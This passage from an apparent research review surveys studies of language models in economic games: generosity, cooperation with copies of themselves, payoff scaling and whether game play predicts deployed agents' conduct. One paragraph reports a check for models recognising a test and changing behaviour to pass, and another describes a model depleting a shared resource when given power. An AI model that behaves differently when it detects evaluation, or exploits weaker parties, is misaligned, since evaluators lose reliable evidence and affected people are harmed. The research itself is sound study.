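In the dictator game, unlike the ultimatum game, the other player can't reject the division, so comparing the two shows how a player acts without the threat of retaliation. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave away more than people did in the dictator game, but only Qwen offered more than people did in the ultimatum game. This suggests that fear of rejection explains less of the GPT and DeepSeek models' generosity than of people's, though the test compared models with people in each game, not each model's dictator gift with its own ultimatum offer.

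Some evidence suggests that models imitate human roles. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave models unequal roles such as principal and teacher and measured how far each speaker adopted the other's style. Most models reproduced the human pattern, but with a smaller difference between high-status and low-status speakers. Models that talk like people in these roles may not make the same decisions, however. In SovSim, Borah found that neutral names hardly changed how GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini played. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that each of five small open models cooperated at a different rate from people, both with fixed partners and with partners that changed between rounds.

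When researchers give a model a goal, it is especially hard to tell the model's own preferences from obedience. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so defection there doesn't show that a model is selfish by default. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were told to care about fairness, the total payoff or only their own payoff. The more capable models followed the instructions, while the weaker GPT-3 models couldn't adjust. Without an instruction, one GPT-3 model consistently chose the largest total payoff.

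A quiz can't easily rule out misunderstanding. GPT-4o mini passed SovSim's questions about sustainable use and still emptied the pool as king. *CoopEval* also suggests that some models don't work out what a rule implies, because players did worse with a fuller record of their partners' past than with a short one, while contracts worked best. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts may do better because agents can more easily see what contracts change.

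*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models from six laboratories on nine benchmarks and concluded that what models say about their own behaviour is generic. Asking a model how it would treat a weaker player is therefore a poor substitute for observing how it plays with one.

### Copies in unequal roles

The design above uses a program as the partner because a copy of the model would add another reason to cooperate. If two players are certain to make the same choice, the only possible outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a selfish player prefers the first. This argument relies on evidential decision theory, in which a player's choice is evidence about what similar players will do. It fails under causal decision theory because choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other player to cooperate.

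In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the total for both players. So a model that cooperates with its copy may be pursuing its own payoff, and may be no kinder than one that defects against a stranger.

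In Kundu and colleagues' theory, similarity (s) is the probability that the partner switches too if the model switches. In the equal donation game, cooperating costs c and returns b with probability s, so it raises the model's expected payoff if s is above c/b. The threshold is the same for δ and w, so similarity is another motive that can't be distinguished from the others in a symmetric game. With the payoffs in their main experiment, the threshold was 50%, a little below the similarity at which most models switched fully to cooperation.

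The theory covers only symmetric games. In an unequal game, "making the same choice" can mean two things. Suppose the strong player's cooperation gives the weak player 5.4, the weak player's cooperation gives the strong player 0.6, and each player still gives up 1 to cooperate. A model that takes into account that it is the strong player and predicts that its copy will make the same move would get 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 from mutual cooperation, so it defects.

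But the copies might reason alike without making the same move. Each could choose a rule for both positions, expecting the other to follow the same rule. If each is equally likely to be strong, the average payoffs are:

| Rule | Strong player | Weak player | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −0.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Only the strong player cooperates | −1 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Only the weak player cooperates | 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 |
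| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best rule is for only the strong player to cooperate. A model that follows this rule chooses it as if it did not know its own role. When it is the strong player, it loses 1 and gets nothing back, which looks like generosity. Kundu and colleagues compare exact copies to one absent-minded agent that acts for every player without recalling its other decisions. The rule in the table extends that idea to an agent that also ignores which position it holds.

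When playing a copy of itself, a model that valued the other player's points as much as its own would make the same choices as a model that was reasoning about its copy. If a dissimilar program replaced the copy, the model that valued the other player's points should keep cooperating and the other should stop. Most experiments in unequal roles have used copies of one model without varying how similar the players were, so their results can't show which of these two reasons a model had for cooperating.

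Models seem to respond to similarity of choice rather than identity. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Some models had appeared to favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. Their apparent self-recognition therefore came from an expectation about how the other player would choose.

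That expectation can be groundless. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise. Training can also change how a model reasons about copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the model Kimi called cooperation with a twin irrational in 0 of 20 answers before reinforcement learning and in 18 of 20 after it. When asked whether the website LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered "no" all 20 times both before and after training.

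### High-stakes stories and bare payoffs

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose well when a game describes a serious situation. The researchers turned risks from a public database into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of one of six symmetric games. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limiting them, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

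Across 15 models, 61% of outcomes were the best for the two players combined. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average was 47%, and individual models ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. More capable models didn't consistently score higher.

Models defected much more when they played the same games without the stories. Given only the payoffs, they defected in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. Selfish play in a bare payoff table may therefore reflect what a model takes to be the correct answer to a game theory question, and be weak evidence of how it would advise a defence minister.

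The models cooperated less when they saw only payoffs than when they saw a story. A model trying to look good on a test should do the opposite, because a payoff table is more obviously a test. But a model might also think that the tester wants the textbook answer, which would lead it to cooperate less when it sees only payoffs. Cobben and colleagues had another model search 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass, and it flagged nine (0.34%). That is reassuring only about awareness that models put into words, and for half of the ten models checked, only a summary of the reasoning was available.

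One result fits calculated self-interest well. In Chicken, the crash rate rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts, because models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve. Their earlier caution had depended on the risk of a crash. A model in a strong position has the same reason to stop yielding if it expects the weaker player to give way.

Cobben and colleagues chose symmetric games for *GT-HARMBENCH* because unequal games mix the strategic problem with differences in power or information. They expect their findings to carry over to unequal versions of the same dilemmas. SovSim is evidence against this, since most models sustained the pool when the players were equals but destroyed it when one player was king. A high score in *GT-HARMBENCH* is therefore weak evidence that a model would use power well.

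### Scale, language and fixed reasoning

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tested whether multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, which doesn't affect the retaliation thresholds, changes models' behaviour. Copies of each of five models played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in five languages, with payoffs multiplied by numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. The payoffs were penalties, and the prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. The table shows how much cooperation varied with the scale. Its last two columns show how many percentage points more a model cooperated when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish.

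| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation | Persona effect, no payoff above 1 | Persona effect, larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

With the smallest payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. With larger payoffs, Qwen and Grok still did so overall, but the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini. Simple obedience can't explain these results. The models may have misread the instruction, because the story was a police interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police. But a misreading can't easily explain why the effect reversed when only the size of the payoffs changed.

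The effect of scale also depended on the language and was largest in English for four of the five models. Some of the difference between languages may come from the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions told agents to maximise a reward while listing penalties. This mismatch doesn't affect comparisons between scales within one language.

These results make it harder to interpret any game that creates inequality by multiplying one player's payoffs. If a model cooperates less in the high-paid position, it may be responding to the inequality or only to the larger numbers. In their experiments with people, Beckenkamp and colleagues controlled for this by also running equal games at both pay levels, and experiments on models need the same control. The donation game above avoids the problem because it presents the model with the same numbers in both positions.

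*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* examines whether models work out their moves. In level-k theory, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, and so on. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level 0 chooses 50, level 1 chooses about 33 and level 2 about 22. People's answers spread across these levels and average about 37. Each Qwen 2.5 model concentrated on one or two answers, and the largest model gave 44.4 at every temperature setting.

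The models also failed to adjust during a public goods game. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But the model kept contributing its usual amount when the prompt identified the last round, at all but one temperature setting. It seems to have associated open-ended games with cooperation without reasoning about what the end of a game implies.

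Simply comparing play with and without a future would make this look like calculated self-interest, so the design above uses two values of δ and includes a future without retaliation. A selfish model in the strong position should change its move between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, while a model that reacts only to the mention of more rounds should not. The finding may not apply to stronger models, since the Qwen models had at most 32 billion parameters and Affonso found that frontier models do defect in the last round. In tournaments with more than 30,000 decisions, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also adjusted to the probability that a game would end, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*.

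### From games to deployment

The first step in showing that games predict a model's conduct in deployment is to show that they predict its behaviour in other games. Za and colleagues used a model's choices in only 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others. Their forecasts accounted for about half of the variation on average (R² of 0.51), and the best reached an R² of 0.70. Choices are also fairly repeatable. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on the same 278 scenarios, 92% of answers matched the model's most common answer to that scenario.

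Lu, Dhanda and colleagues provide evidence from outside such games. They used examples from economic games to train one version of GPT-4o on selfish choices and another on Kantian ones, then had each set prices in a market with two firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the Kantian version charged much less. When the prompt encouraged collusion, both charged more than the equilibrium price, but the Kantian version raised its prices less. Both versions also faced a moral dilemma about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish version became less willing to buy the car when the passengers were family members, while the Kantian version's answers stayed the same.

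Like a player in these experiments, a deployed agent gets its role, goal and set of actions from a prompt. Because one model can act for millions of people, even a modest tendency to exploit weaker partners would matter.

The argument against judging a model by its play is that small changes to a game can outweigh the differences between models. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Anthropic's models had the best average results and Grok 4.1 Fast was among the worst. In the payoff-scaling experiment, Grok 4.20 cooperated up to 91% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never more than 45%. The two studies tested different versions, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but someone using them to choose the more cooperative provider would reach opposite conclusions. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families.

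Deployment also changes the model's role from giving advice, as in *GT-HARMBENCH*, to acting by itself. Llama 3.3's ultimatum offers show how much that difference can matter. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) argues that a model's choices in such games reflect statistical patterns from training, not genuine intentions or goals. If so, a new situation may produce a different pattern. But a pattern can still be predictable, so this objection applies more to claims about a model's motives than to forecasts of its behaviour.

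The favourable evidence also has limits. The forecasts by Za and colleagues concern other game scenarios, not the work of deployed agents. The pricing experiment shows that training can give a model preferences that carry over to new tasks, but not that an ordinary model's play reveals such preferences. Untrained GPT-4o changed its prices more between the two prompts than either trained version did. Project Deal shows that an advantage in capability can affect prices for real goods, but it doesn't show how an agent behaves when it could safely exploit someone.

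The data are much better suited to predicting how a model will act in situations close to the ones tested than to judging its character in general. A company that wants to know how its purchasing agent will treat small suppliers should therefore test that agent with its real prompt, as both the stronger and the weaker party, with and without future business at stake. To check how reliable such tests are, researchers could use 5 to 10 of them to predict an agent's offers in a market like Project Deal and then compare the predictions with its actual offers.
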